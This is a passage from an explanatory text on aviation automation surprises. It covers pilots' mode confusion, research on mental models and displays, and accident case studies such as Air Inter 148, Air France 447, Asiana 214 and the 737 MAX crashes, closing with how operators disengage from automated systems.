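The signals of a change may be weak. A mode change appears as a new label on a crowded display, and sometimes the only signal is that something disappears. In a simulator, Sarter and Woods cut off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator vanished from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes (not precisely timed) to realise there was a problem, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing an indication is a poor way to announce a fault.

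Finally, the pilot's mental model of the system is usually accurate in routine flight but wrong in unusual situations. Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught some basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest on the job. A pilot who has learned a set of recipes can fly for months without meeting a case where they fail, so the gaps in the pilot's understanding go uncorrected.

### A climb that changes mode by itself

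The autopilot controls a climb differently depending on its mode. In vertical speed mode, it raises or lowers the nose to hold the climb rate the pilot has set, while the automatic throttles adjust the engines to maintain airspeed. In level change mode, the engines provide climbing power and the autopilot uses the nose to hold the airspeed, so the aircraft climbs at whatever rate the engines can sustain.

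Suppose a pilot selects vertical speed mode and sets a climb of 2,500 feet a minute. As the aircraft climbs, the air gets thinner and the engines produce less thrust, until even at full power they can sustain only 1,500 feet a minute. The autopilot keeps the nose up to hold 2,500, so the aircraft loses airspeed and could eventually stall. To prevent this, the autopilot reverts to level change mode when the airspeed leaves the permitted range, without any command from the crew. The nose drops and the rate of climb falls.

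Engineers describe such behaviour as a state machine, which is a list of the states a machine can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Each row of this table is one transition:

| Current mode | Event | Next mode of the machine | Next mode in the pilot's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical speed | Aircraft approaches its target altitude | Altitude capture | Altitude capture |
| Vertical speed | Pilot selects level change | Level change | Level change |
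| Vertical speed | Airspeed leaves the permitted range | Level change | Vertical speed |

The pilot's model lacks the transition in the last row. While the airspeed stays within its range, the model's predictions are correct, so the pilot has no evidence that anything is missing. When the speed falls below that range, the pilot still expects the aircraft to climb at 2,500 feet a minute and gain the next 5,000 feet in two minutes. At 1,500 feet a minute, the climb takes three minutes and twenty seconds, which matters if air traffic control has asked the crew to be above another aircraft sooner.

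Sarter and Woods asked 20 pilots what would happen if they used too high a rate of climb in vertical speed mode. None of the 6 who were finishing their training on the aircraft could answer correctly, nor could 5 of the 14 who had experience flying it.

The missing rule can be stated in one sentence that any pilot can understand. Pilots who could not predict the reversion had either not learned the rule or could not recall it. The reversion has a good reason, so its opacity differs in kind from that of Thompson's chess table, which contained no reasons to give.

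### When a display is adequate

Degani and Heymann proposed a way to find such problems by analysis before they occur in flight. They compare the machine's actual behaviour with the user's task, the user's model of the machine, and the interface that displays the machine's state. The interface and the user's model are adequate if together they always let the user predict which outcome relevant to the task will come next. The user's model may omit anything that doesn't affect the task.

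In one invented example, a user presses a button and the machine moves either to a safe state or to one with an undesired effect, such as deploying the engines' thrust reversers in flight, depending on a hidden condition. The user needs to know that this condition exists, because otherwise a light that displays it is no help. The user also needs to see whether the condition currently holds, because without a light even someone who knows about it can only guess what the machine will do.

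In the climb example, the pilot must know that vertical speed mode will end if the airspeed leaves the permitted range, and must be able to see how close the airspeed is to the limit. Degani and Heymann's own example is worse because the display does not show the crucial number.

An aircraft is climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet in vertical speed mode. At 7,000 feet the autopilot changes by itself to capture mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off. At 8,500 feet air traffic control tells the crew to go back down, and the pilot dials in the new altitude. If the new altitude is 8,000 feet, the aircraft descends to it and levels off, but if it is 6,000 feet, the aircraft keeps climbing indefinitely.

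The outcome depends on whether the new altitude is above or below the one at which capture mode began, here 7,000 feet. According to Degani and Heymann, neither the manual nor pilots' training mentioned this rule. Teaching it would not have solved the problem, because the altitude at which capture begins varies from climb to climb and the interface does not record it. A pilot would have to notice the mode change as it happened and read the altitude off a moving scale.

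They quote a crew who had this problem. The aircraft was at 26,500 feet, climbing to 27,000, when the controller cleared it to descend to 24,000. The first officer dialled in 24,000, but the aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute. No warning sounded, and neither pilot noticed until the controller asked for their altitude, which by then was 28,500 feet. At that rate, the mistake had lasted nearly seven minutes.

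Meeting Degani and Heymann's condition makes a correct prediction possible, but a busy pilot may still not make one. The crew at 28,500 feet did not notice that their altitude display showed them climbing. The condition is most useful for detecting designs that would force even an attentive, fully trained pilot to guess.

### What pilots knew about their own aircraft

To investigate the reasons for Wiener's ratings, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline. Only 135 (15 per cent) replied, and 45 per cent of those agreed that they still did not understand some modes and features of the flight management system. Pilots with problems to report had more reason to reply, but even if everyone who did not reply understood the system perfectly, about 60 of the 887 did not.

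The largest group of pilots' reports, 63, concerned vertical navigation, the mode that manages climbs and descents, and 38 of these were about its logic and calculations. Many pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not anticipate what it would do to follow that path. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded, most often from vertical speed to level change. But 54 reports were about entries that the computer rejected. The airline used three slightly different versions of the software, and an entry that worked in one might fail in another, so those pilots had trouble with inconsistent equipment rather than with reasoning they could not follow.

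Sarter and Woods then tested 20 volunteers in a training simulator. Fourteen were experienced pilots, with an average of about 1,000 hours in glass cockpits, and the other six were completing their training. Each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, designed around the problems found in the survey. An observer recorded what the pilot did and, at quiet moments, asked what the automation would do next or how the pilot would handle an imagined event.

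Fewer than 6 of the 20 pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. On seven other tasks, more than 14 gave wrong or incomplete answers. One of these tasks was to explain how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, the automatic throttles push the engines towards take-off power, and if the pilot pulls the levers back, they will advance again. The pilot must therefore disconnect the automatic throttles first. Sixteen pilots left out this step. Of the four who included it, one believed it was standard procedure and did not know what it was for.

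Another question was how to get out of approach mode, which guides the aircraft down to the runway, if air traffic control suddenly ordered a turn. Three pilots knew all three methods that would have worked, and seven knew none. Some pilots in the survey had faced this problem close to the ground in real flights. One crew tried two other modes, neither of which would engage, and finally turned off all the automation.

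The researchers chose situations that they expected to cause trouble, so their results cannot be used to estimate how often pilots make such mistakes. Pilots also answered some questions in words, and might have done better using the controls. But the study revealed gaps in their knowledge that they were unaware of. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." If that is common, surveys that ask pilots whether they understand the system will underestimate the problem.

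After studying the 737-300, the same two researchers collected accounts of surprises from pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation had more independence and authority over the flight than earlier designs. Drawing on that work and the earlier studies, Woods and Sarter conclude that the difficulties are more than separate glitches. They find that surprises are most likely when automation acts without an immediate instruction, the user's mental model of it has gaps, and the feedback is weak.

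Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe tested understanding more directly in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*. They described surprising events to airline pilots and asked them to explain the cause of each. They analysed answers from 178 pilots, each of whom received three of the five events.

| Event | Pilots who gave only acceptable explanations |
|---|---|
| After a sharp turn, the aircraft flies through the radio beam that leads to the runway | 83% |
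| The pilot sets a lower altitude during capture, and the aircraft keeps climbing | 49% |
| The aircraft does not turn when the pilot selects a new heading just after take-off | 48% |
| The pilot enters a change of runway, but the aircraft does not join the new approach | 29% |
| The aircraft misses the altitude limits in a correctly programmed descent | 21% |

Pilots did best on the event they could understand from flying by hand, since a human pilot who turned too late would also overshoot the beam. They did worst on the two that depended on calculations and stored data inside the flight management computer. This fits Muggleton and Michie's definition of intelligibility, in which users can follow a machine when its concepts match their own. Degani and Heymann had analysed the second event, and about half the pilots could give an acceptable cause for it. The rule was therefore less obscure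 by then than Degani and Heymann had believed, but 42 per cent of the pilots gave no acceptable explanation.

### How often surprises happen

de Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experiences about three surprises a year. *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), which uses the same survey, adds that the typical respondent made 28 flights a month, so a surprise occurs on roughly one flight in 110. In about 90 per cent of the cases, the aircraft did not end up in an undesired condition, and only one pilot reported any damage. If a pilot has three surprises a year and one in ten has such an effect, he or she can expect a reportable event about once every three years.

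Pilots had to recall their most recent surprise, and they could report only those they had noticed. They also interpreted "surprise" broadly. One had programmed a new approach and watched the aircraft turn back towards its starting point. The pilot wrote that the reason was clear and that the surprise had lasted a fraction of a second, so the machine's reasoning was not hard to follow in this case.

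*Models of Automation Surprise* asked pilots what had caused their last surprise. A system malfunction was included in the answers of 63 per cent, while only 19 per cent mentioned a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems. The study treats the reported malfunctions as misunderstandings because aircraft systems are so reliable. This interpretation is plausible and agrees with Degani and Heymann's account of the autopilot that always checks OK, but the researchers had no maintenance records to confirm it.

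*Understanding Automation Surprise* (Trippe and Mauro, 2015) suggests that some of the malfunctions were real. It examines 234 surprises that American airline crews reported to a confidential safety database in 2012. Of the 213 with an identifiable trigger, 24 per cent apparently began with the automation or another technical system, and 66 per cent with a pilot's action. In about half of the latter, the pilot was trying to carry out an instruction from air traffic control.

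The reported surprises were also more serious than those in the Dutch survey. In 64 per cent of the reported cases, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. The two findings are compatible because crews are more likely to report an event that took them off course than one that merely puzzled them. The Dutch survey gives a better idea of how often surprises occur, while the database shows how the worse ones develop.

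### Whether harmless surprises matter

Woods and Sarter worry about automation surprises because pilots need time to recover from them. A crew that discovers the misunderstanding only when the aircraft does something strange may have too little time left, and this has happened in some accidents. It is fair to object that researchers have made too much of these surprises if nine in ten do nothing to the aircraft. Woods and Sarter accept that most of these breakdowns have no significant consequences, and they credit the skill of pilots, who usually notice the problem and recover.

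The timing of surprises makes this worse. Trippe and Mauro found that 55 per cent of the reported cases occurred during arrival and approach and 13 per cent during the cruise. Near an airport, air traffic control gives more instructions, so pilots change modes and targets more often. They also have other aircraft around them and less height in which to correct a mistake. The crew who climbed to 28,500 feet by accident only had to answer a controller's question and descend, but they could have collided with another aircraft if one had been in the way.

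Surprise can also delay the correction. In FLYING's *What's It Doing Now?*, an airline pilot describes reaching busy airspace after an eight-hour flight across the Atlantic, when the aircraft rolled to the right. The other pilot had misprogrammed the automation, and both were baffled. The article argues that pilots correct an unexpected climb or descent immediately, but tend to try to understand an unexpected turn before correcting it. It advises pilots to level the wings by hand first and look for the reason afterwards. One pilot's experience proves little about others, but the advice is sound whenever finding the explanation takes longer than correcting the flight path.

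### Whether surprises fade with experience

Some evidence suggests that pilots have less trouble with the automation as they gain experience. In Sarter and Woods's survey, 51 per cent of the pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft agreed that there were modes they did not understand, while two-thirds of those with more hours disagreed. Of the pilots new to glass cockpits, 54 per cent agreed, compared with 11 per cent of those who had flown one before, although the second group had only 19 pilots. De Boer and Hurts likewise found that pilots with less flying experience had more surprises.

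In tests of what pilots know, however, experience made only a limited difference. Experienced pilots in the simulator study did much better than trainees on only three tasks, including predicting the change out of vertical speed mode. There was no major difference on the aborted take-off. Mauro and colleagues found no relation between flight experience and the quality of pilots' explanations. The captains in their sample averaged nearly 11,000 flight hours and the first officers about 2,400. The captains rated the flight management system as slightly more understandable than the first officers did, but explained the events no better.

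Both sets of results make sense if pilots learn to avoid the parts of the system they do not understand. Sarter and Woods observed that pilots settle on a few familiar methods and switch to the simpler modes on the panel when things become complicated. Such a pilot would be surprised less often each year without understanding the machine any better. Avoidance works until air traffic control or a technical failure creates a situation that the familiar methods do not cover. No study followed the same pilots over several years, so this explanation remains untested.

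This selective avoidance is the clearest sign in the cockpit studies that pilots withdraw from automation, and it is limited. Of the Dutch pilots who described a surprise, 59 per cent reported that it had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 9 per cent chose one of the three highest ratings for loss of trust. In the American reports, crews took over by hand after 45 per cent of the surprises and used automation to recover from the rest. Pilots who could not predict the machine on one flight went back to relying on it, which is hard to reconcile with the premise that people distrust or abandon what they cannot follow. But pilots know that the equipment works nearly all the time, and an airline pilot who refused to use it would soon lose the job.

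## Accidents in which crews could not read the automation

Most automation surprises do no harm because the crew recovers in time. In a few accidents the crew did not recover in time, and flight recorders showed investigators, to the second, what the machine did and how the pilots responded. With those timings, one can ask whether an explanation could have reached the pilots soon enough to help.

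### One number with two meanings

On the night of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter descended through cloud towards Strasbourg and hit a mountain about ten nautical miles short of the runway. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. The French Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes a control on which the same digits could mean two things.

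The pilots had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. In the A320, a pilot set the descent by turning a knob and reading a number in a small window. In one mode the number was the angle of the flight path, and in the other it was the vertical speed. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3" and a vertical speed of 3,300 feet a minute as "33". A separate button in the middle of the panel switched between the modes, and the letters showing which mode was active were a third of the size of the numbers.

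The two settings produce very different descents. An aircraft flying at 145 knots covers about 14,700 feet each minute. On a slope of 3.3 degrees, it loses about 5.8 feet for every 100 feet it moves forward, or about 850 feet a minute. The Air Inter aircraft descended at 3,300 feet a minute. It was flying faster than 145 knots, but even at its impact speed of 190 knots, a slope of 3.3 degrees requires a descent of only about 1,100 feet a minute.

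The descent lasted 58 seconds. At 850 feet a minute the aircraft would have lost about 800 feet, but it lost almost 2,400. For the last 41 seconds, the vertical speed indicator showed amber at the end of its scale. The airspeed also rose, and 28 seconds before impact the captain began to extend the airbrakes without questioning why. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway, because a tight turn had left the aircraft to one side of the approach track, and neither mentioned the rate of descent. An automatic voice called out a height of 200 feet one second before impact.

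The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. Air Inter had tested such a system in 1976 and 1977 and rejected it, in particular because it gave too many false alarms. The investigating commission concluded that a warning system, with a suitable procedure for using it, would have given the crew one last chance to notice the danger. False alarms led to disuse here, though the airline's managers, not the pilots, made the choice.

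The commission could not establish for certain why the aircraft descended so fast. It judged two explanations "quite probable". In one, the pilots believed they were in the angle mode, because they had forgotten to press the mode button or had pressed an identical button nearby. In the other, the captain knew that the vertical speed mode was active but dialled in the number from his briefing without thinking about its units. The commission could not rule out a fault in the panel, but considered it very improbable. It could not show that the layout of the controls had caused the accident, but thought the layout made confusion considerably more likely.

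The captain's behaviour counts against the view that pilots withdraw from machines they distrust. He had put off moving to the A320 for as long as he could. Seven weeks before the accident, an A320 he was flying had begun to descend at 5,000 feet a minute, and neither the airline nor Airbus could tell him why. He still left the final descent to the autopilot and stopped checking it. The commission thought he was probably almost totally confident that the autopilot would do what he believed he had told it to do. It added that a pilot may be wary of an aircraft as a whole and still trust the functions that resemble those of older aircraft.

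Inexperience probably also contributed. The captain had flown the A320 for 162 hours and the first officer for 61. The commission cites a study estimating that pilots need about 800 hours to learn the limits of what they know about such an aircraft.

### A warning that stopped while the aircraft was still stalled

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, published its final report three years later, after searchers had recovered the flight recorders from the sea floor.

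The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet and the captain had gone to rest when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measurements disagreed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The flight controls also changed to "alternate law", in which the computers no longer prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft.

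An aircraft stalls when the angle at which its wings meet the air, called the angle of attack, becomes too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The first officer at the controls raised it instead, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet while losing speed. A stall warning had sounded briefly twice when the autopilot disconnected. At 2:10:51 it began again and continued for 54 seconds. The first officer at the controls selected full thrust and kept pulling the nose up, and neither first officer mentioned the warning.

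The warning then stopped, although the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. By design, the computers reject the angle of attack when the measured airspeed is below 60 knots, and without a valid angle they cannot trigger the warning. About half a minute later the pilot correctly pushed the nose down, the airspeed measurements became valid again, and the warning restarted. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

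The captain was the only pilot who could look at the situation afresh. He had returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42, so he would have heard the continuous warning, which was the clearest clue, for only about three seconds before it stopped.

The misleading silence cannot explain the start of the accident, because the two first officers had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of continuous warning. In its conclusions, BEA suggests other reasons why they did not respond. The short warnings at the beginning may have seemed false. The pilots had little training in stalls and may have mistaken the aircraft's shaking for a sign of excessive speed. The flight director, which displays bars showing the pilot how to steer, disappeared and reappeared several times and may have led them to think they were acting correctly.

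The crew also had part of the explanation almost immediately. Eleven seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the first officer who was not flying said that they had lost the speeds, and then that they were in alternate law. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which was based on setting a safe pitch and thrust. BEA found that no message on the display clearly indicated that the airspeeds disagreed. Such a message might have led the pilots to the procedure, although one of them had already noticed the airspeed problem.

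### An autothrottle that had stopped controlling speed

Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, was landing at San Francisco on 6 July 2013 when it struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. In *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes how the pilots turned off the plane's automatic speed control without realising it.

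The aircraft was too high five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the panel. According to *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013*, that altitude was 3,000 feet, set in case the crew had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was already below 2,000 feet, so the automation started a climb.

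The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle then switched to its "hold" mode and no longer controlled airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change. All three told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to maintain the speed they had selected.

Another rule nearly caused the autothrottle to control the airspeed. When both flight directors are off and the autopilot is disconnected, the autothrottle resets to its speed mode. Some pilots had an informal habit of turning off both flight directors before switching one back on. Slides from the NTSB investigation show that on this approach the two switches were never off at the same moment, so the reset did not occur.

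The pilots could have noticed that something was wrong without knowing either rule. The display showed the hold mode, the levers stayed at idle, and the airspeed was falling. At 500 feet the aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet a minute, and the approach did not meet the requirements for continuing. One of the pilots called out "speed" at 90 feet, when the airspeed had fallen to 110 knots, 27 below the selected speed. He added thrust to abandon the landing, but too late to clear the seawall.

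According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the NTSB listed mainly crew errors as the probable cause: mismanaging the descent, unintentionally turning off automatic speed control, monitoring the airspeed poorly and abandoning the landing too late. It said the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's documentation described inadequately, contributed to the accident. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's acting chairman, said the crew had "over-relied on automated systems without fully understanding how they interacted", according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014). If he is right, the pilots relied too much on automation they did not fully understand, whereas the original worry was that users would distrust such systems.

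### A trim function that the manuals left out

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea about eleven minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, which had a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

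Boeing added MCAS because the MAX handled differently from earlier 737s at high angles of attack. When a sensor measured such an angle during manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down. It used only one sensor at a time, so a falsely high reading from that sensor would make it push the nose down. MCAS would stop when the pilot used the trim switches on the control column, then start again a few seconds later.

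The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high. The control column shook, the airspeed and altitude readings conflicted, and the nose kept going down. The pilots countered MCAS more than twenty times before losing control. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports that the head of the Indonesian investigation said neither the flight manual nor the crew's training had included information about MCAS. The pilots therefore could not have worked out what was moving the tail, however well they had studied the aircraft.

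Boeing had assumed during design that pilots would respond to such a problem within three seconds. Investigators quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* concluded that this assumption was incorrect and that the crew "did not understand or know how to resolve" what was happening. Boeing had also intended the MAX to show pilots a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error made the message work only on aircraft with an optional display, which Lion Air had not bought.

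The investigators blamed more than the missing information. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, they listed nine contributing factors, including the way the pilots flew the aircraft by hand and divided their work, and one investigator said the crash would not have happened without all nine. The aircraft's previous flight supports this view. MCAS activated repeatedly on that flight too, and that crew knew no more about it, but a third pilot was riding in the cockpit. Without finding out what MCAS was doing, they turned off the electric trim with two cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta, trimming the aircraft by hand.

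By the time of the Ethiopian accident, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had told airlines how to recognise the problem and use the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian pilots used them about 35 seconds after MCAS first pushed the nose down. But they had left the engines near take-off power, and the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the hand wheel that moves the tail. They apparently restored the electric trim to get the nose up, and MCAS then pushed it down for the last time. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS. BEA and the NTSB agreed that it had started the accident, but objected that the final report neglected the crew's performance. The pilots had been told enough to find the correct switches, but they still could not recover.

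### A fault that lasted five seconds

In a more recent case, the crew had no chance to diagnose the problem. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* reports that the movement lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa and landed without further trouble.

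AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* reproduces JetBlue's report that the pilots got a message about a pitch fault in "ELAC 2". An ELAC is a computer that turns commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces. The message identified the suspect part, which JetBlue's engineers later replaced, but gave no reason for the failure.

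Airbus announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 aircraft might need a fix. European and American regulators required the fix the same day. *FLYING* magazine soon reported, in *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*, that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed it.

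The NTSB has been more cautious about the cause. Its account, *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), mentions only that Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a "possible contributing factor". It does not mention radiation. Specialists have examined the computers in France with NTSB investigators present. In August 2026, NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive of the board's records, still carried the same account, with the investigation open and no probable cause determined. Airbus and the regulators have acted on the explanation that data inside the computer was corrupted, which is plausible, but the NTSB has not confirmed it.

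### Which crews an explanation could have helped

Pilots cannot use an explanation unless it contains something they need and arrives in time. The six flights differ greatly in both respects.

| Flight | Behaviour of the automation | What the crew needed to be told | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Inter 148 | Probably worked as designed, but the crew misread or mis-set it | The autopilot is descending four times too fast | 58 seconds from the start of the descent |
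| Air France 447 | Disconnected because of false airspeed data, then stopped its stall warning | The airspeeds are unreliable, and later, the aircraft is stalled | 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning |
| Asiana 214 | Worked as designed, but the crew misunderstood it | The autothrottle is not controlling speed | About 25 seconds from 500 feet, at 1,200 feet a minute |
| Lion Air 610 | Acted on false data through a function that Boeing had not disclosed to pilots | MCAS is pushing the nose down because of one faulty sensor | Several minutes |
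| Ethiopian 302 | Acted on false data through a function that pilots by then knew about | How to regain control after turning off the trim | Less than four minutes |
| JetBlue 1230 | Possibly used data corrupted inside a computer | Nothing they could have acted on | Four to five seconds |

Lion Air 610 is the strongest case for giving crews an explanation. The pilots knew that something was wrong, had several minutes to respond, and lacked a fact that Boeing could have given them in a sentence. A message naming the faulty sensor and the cut-out switches would have taken a few seconds to read. The previous crew succeeded without such a message, but they had an extra pilot to help them look for a solution.

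On the Air Inter and Asiana flights, the necessary explanations were equally short, but the pilots had no reason to ask for them. MYCIN's WHY command helps a physician who already finds a question odd. The Asiana pilots believed the autothrottle was holding their speed, so they would not have used such a command at 500 feet. They needed an unprompted signal that it had stopped. The display provided one, the word HOLD, but they missed it. A more noticeable signal might have worked, but by attracting their attention rather than by giving a reason.

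The commission on the Air Inter accident similarly examined how likely a crew was to notice each indication without looking for it. When the A320's active mode changes, a box appears around the new label for ten seconds. A pilot can read the label only when looking within about two degrees of it, so a pilot watching the centre of the navigation display can easily miss the change. The main flight display showed the selected heading, speed and altitude but not the selected rate of descent, so the pilots could not check this crucial number where they had been trained to check the others.

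Air France 447 is harder to judge. The crew knew that something was wrong, and one of them had named the problem, but they still did not take the right action. BEA concluded that the pilots' attempts to understand the situation and their cooperation broke down together within a minute. A clear message might have helped in the first few seconds. After that, an instruction to lower the nose might have been more useful than an explanation of the probes, the computers and alternate law. But the stall warning was already meant to prompt that action, and the pilots did not respond to it.

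On JetBlue 1230, an explanation was useful only to people other than the pilots, who could not have read and acted on a sentence about a control computer before the autopilot corrected the problem. The fault message helped JetBlue's engineers find the part, and the recorded data helped Airbus look for a weakness in thousands of other aircraft. Gorry had likewise wanted medical programs to explain themselves mainly so that experts could repair them.

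### The same failures on flights that landed safely

These flights are a selected sample. Investigators write long reports about aircraft that crash, so anyone who reads only those reports will see automation fail and pilots miss the failure. Comparable events on other flights give a fairer picture.

The Air Inter commission estimated that pilots made this kind of mode error, and failed to notice it for some time, about once in 100,000 flying hours. A fleet flying a million hours would have about ten such errors, nearly all of them harmless. Crews also made the error fairly often in training, where they generally caught it quickly. The mistake made by Air Inter's pilots was therefore not a freak one.

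Other crews had lost their airspeed readings at high altitude before Air France 447. BEA found that they had repeatedly failed to apply the proper procedure, yet their aircraft did not crash. Air France 447 differed in that it climbed steeply after losing its airspeed readings.

The Asiana pilots misunderstood the autothrottle, and similar behaviour had surprised an FAA test pilot who was testing the Boeing 787 in 2010. Test pilots know far more about an aircraft's systems than most airline pilots do, so this is good evidence that the rule was hard to anticipate. The pilot recovered and reported the problem, and Boeing added a note to the 787's manual.

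For *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a working group advising the FAA tried to look beyond individual accidents. Its members came from the agency, manufacturers, airlines, pilots' unions and research organisations. They examined 46 accidents and major incidents, 734 voluntary reports to a confidential safety database, and observations from more than 9,000 ordinary flights with a trained observer in the cockpit.

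The group found that pilots still made errors in selecting and understanding autopilot modes and in programming the flight management system, although an FAA team had pointed out such problems in 1996. Pilots also sometimes relied too much on automatic systems and were reluctant to intervene. They generally coped well with equipment failures, but gaps in their knowledge of the systems could make this harder, especially when no checklist fitted the failure. The Lion Air crew were in this position five years later. The group was also concerned about pilots' manual flying skills, which is a separate problem from whether they understood the automation.

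The working group chose accidents and incidents that involved control of the flight path, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of all accidents involved automation. The group concluded from observations of ordinary flights and its other evidence that pilots regularly prevent accidents by adapting to unexpected circumstances. An accident database leaves out these successes, as well as the occasions when automation prevents a pilot's mistake from doing harm.

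### Whether automation has made flying safer

Airline travel became much safer over the decades in which cockpits became more automated. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 2024 how many times passengers boarded flights worldwide for each passenger killed in an accident or attack:

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
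| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk in the last period was about one thirty-ninth of the risk in the first, even though the last period includes both 737 MAX accidents. Risk kept falling as glass cockpits spread through airline fleets from the 1980s onwards. If crews' difficulties with these cockpits had been a major source of danger, we would expect the improvement to have slowed or reversed.

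The figures do not show how much of the improvement came from automation. Engines became more reliable, weather forecasts and air traffic control improved, and airlines trained crews to work together better. Airlines also fitted ground proximity warnings, and later versions compared the aircraft's position with a map of the terrain. These alarms are automatic, but they are very different from a flight management system that pilots have to program and supervise. After the Asiana accident, Hart said that automation has made aviation safer, but he gave no figures to separate its effect from the others.

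Automation can make flying much safer overall and still cause accidents worth preventing. Suppose a fleet of older aircraft would have 20 accidents over a given number of flights. New automation prevents 18 of them but causes one new accident because the crew misunderstands it, leaving three in total. Going back to the older cockpits would be a terrible mistake, but the airline could still prevent a third of the remaining accidents by addressing the new kind.

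## How operators and professionals stop engaging with a system

The captain of the Air Inter flight stopped engaging with the autopilot when he let it fly the final descent without checking it, although he was still responsible for the aircraft. A user can reject a machine's advice and still be engaged with the machine. A physician who compares a program's diagnosis with the patient's symptoms and rejects it has engaged with the program, and so has a pilot who tries an autopilot, finds the ride too rough and flies by hand.

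People disengage from a system in three ways. Some leave it unused without considering what it could offer, usually because they trust it too little. Others leave it running but intervene only when trouble is obvious, often too late. This also tends to begin with doubt, though operators may doubt their own ability as much as the machine's. Still others trust the system too much and accept whatever it produces without question.

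### Ignoring the computer or switching it off

Martin, Kivinen and colleagues (1991), in *Appropriate Automation Integrating Technical, Human, Organizational, Economic and Cultural Factors*, describe what happened when process plants installed computers to calculate the best settings. An operator knows the plant as a set of separate limits and deals with them one at a time. For example, the operator may have learned never to let a certain temperature go much above 435 degrees, because solid carbon then builds up in one of the vessels. The computer adjusts all the settings together. It may recommend 439 degrees, along with a flow rate 0.7 per cent higher and a pressure 0.8 bar lower, which make the extra heat safe. But it displays these numbers without relating them to the limits, so the recommendation looks dangerous to the operator. Since managers will hold the operator responsible if the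 process goes wrong, the operator ignores the computer.

This case fits the premise that people withdraw from machines they cannot follow. The operator can read every number but has no concept that fits the combination. Martin and colleagues present this as a typical difficulty and do not count how many operators behaved this way. Responsibility also matters in their account, because an operator who would not be blamed for an upset might have been willing to try the new settings.

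Operators may also switch off automation for reasons that have little to do with understanding it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where the night shift went back to manual control unless managers were present. She connects this with the value of skill, which assures operators that they can take over when necessary and gives them status at work and outside it. Operators who only monitor a system have a boring but very responsible job with no chance to develop the skills it requires, and better explanations of the computer's decisions would not give them more to do.

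Operators sometimes have good reason not to use a system. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

### The hot-strip mill at IJmuiden

A hot-strip mill rolls heated slabs of steel into long, thin strips. According to Michie and Johnston, the Dutch company Estel Hoogovens installed a highly automated one at IJmuiden in 1975. Managers expected productivity to rise, but output fell. They called in consultants from the British Steel Corporation, who blamed the design of the interface between the operators and the machine.

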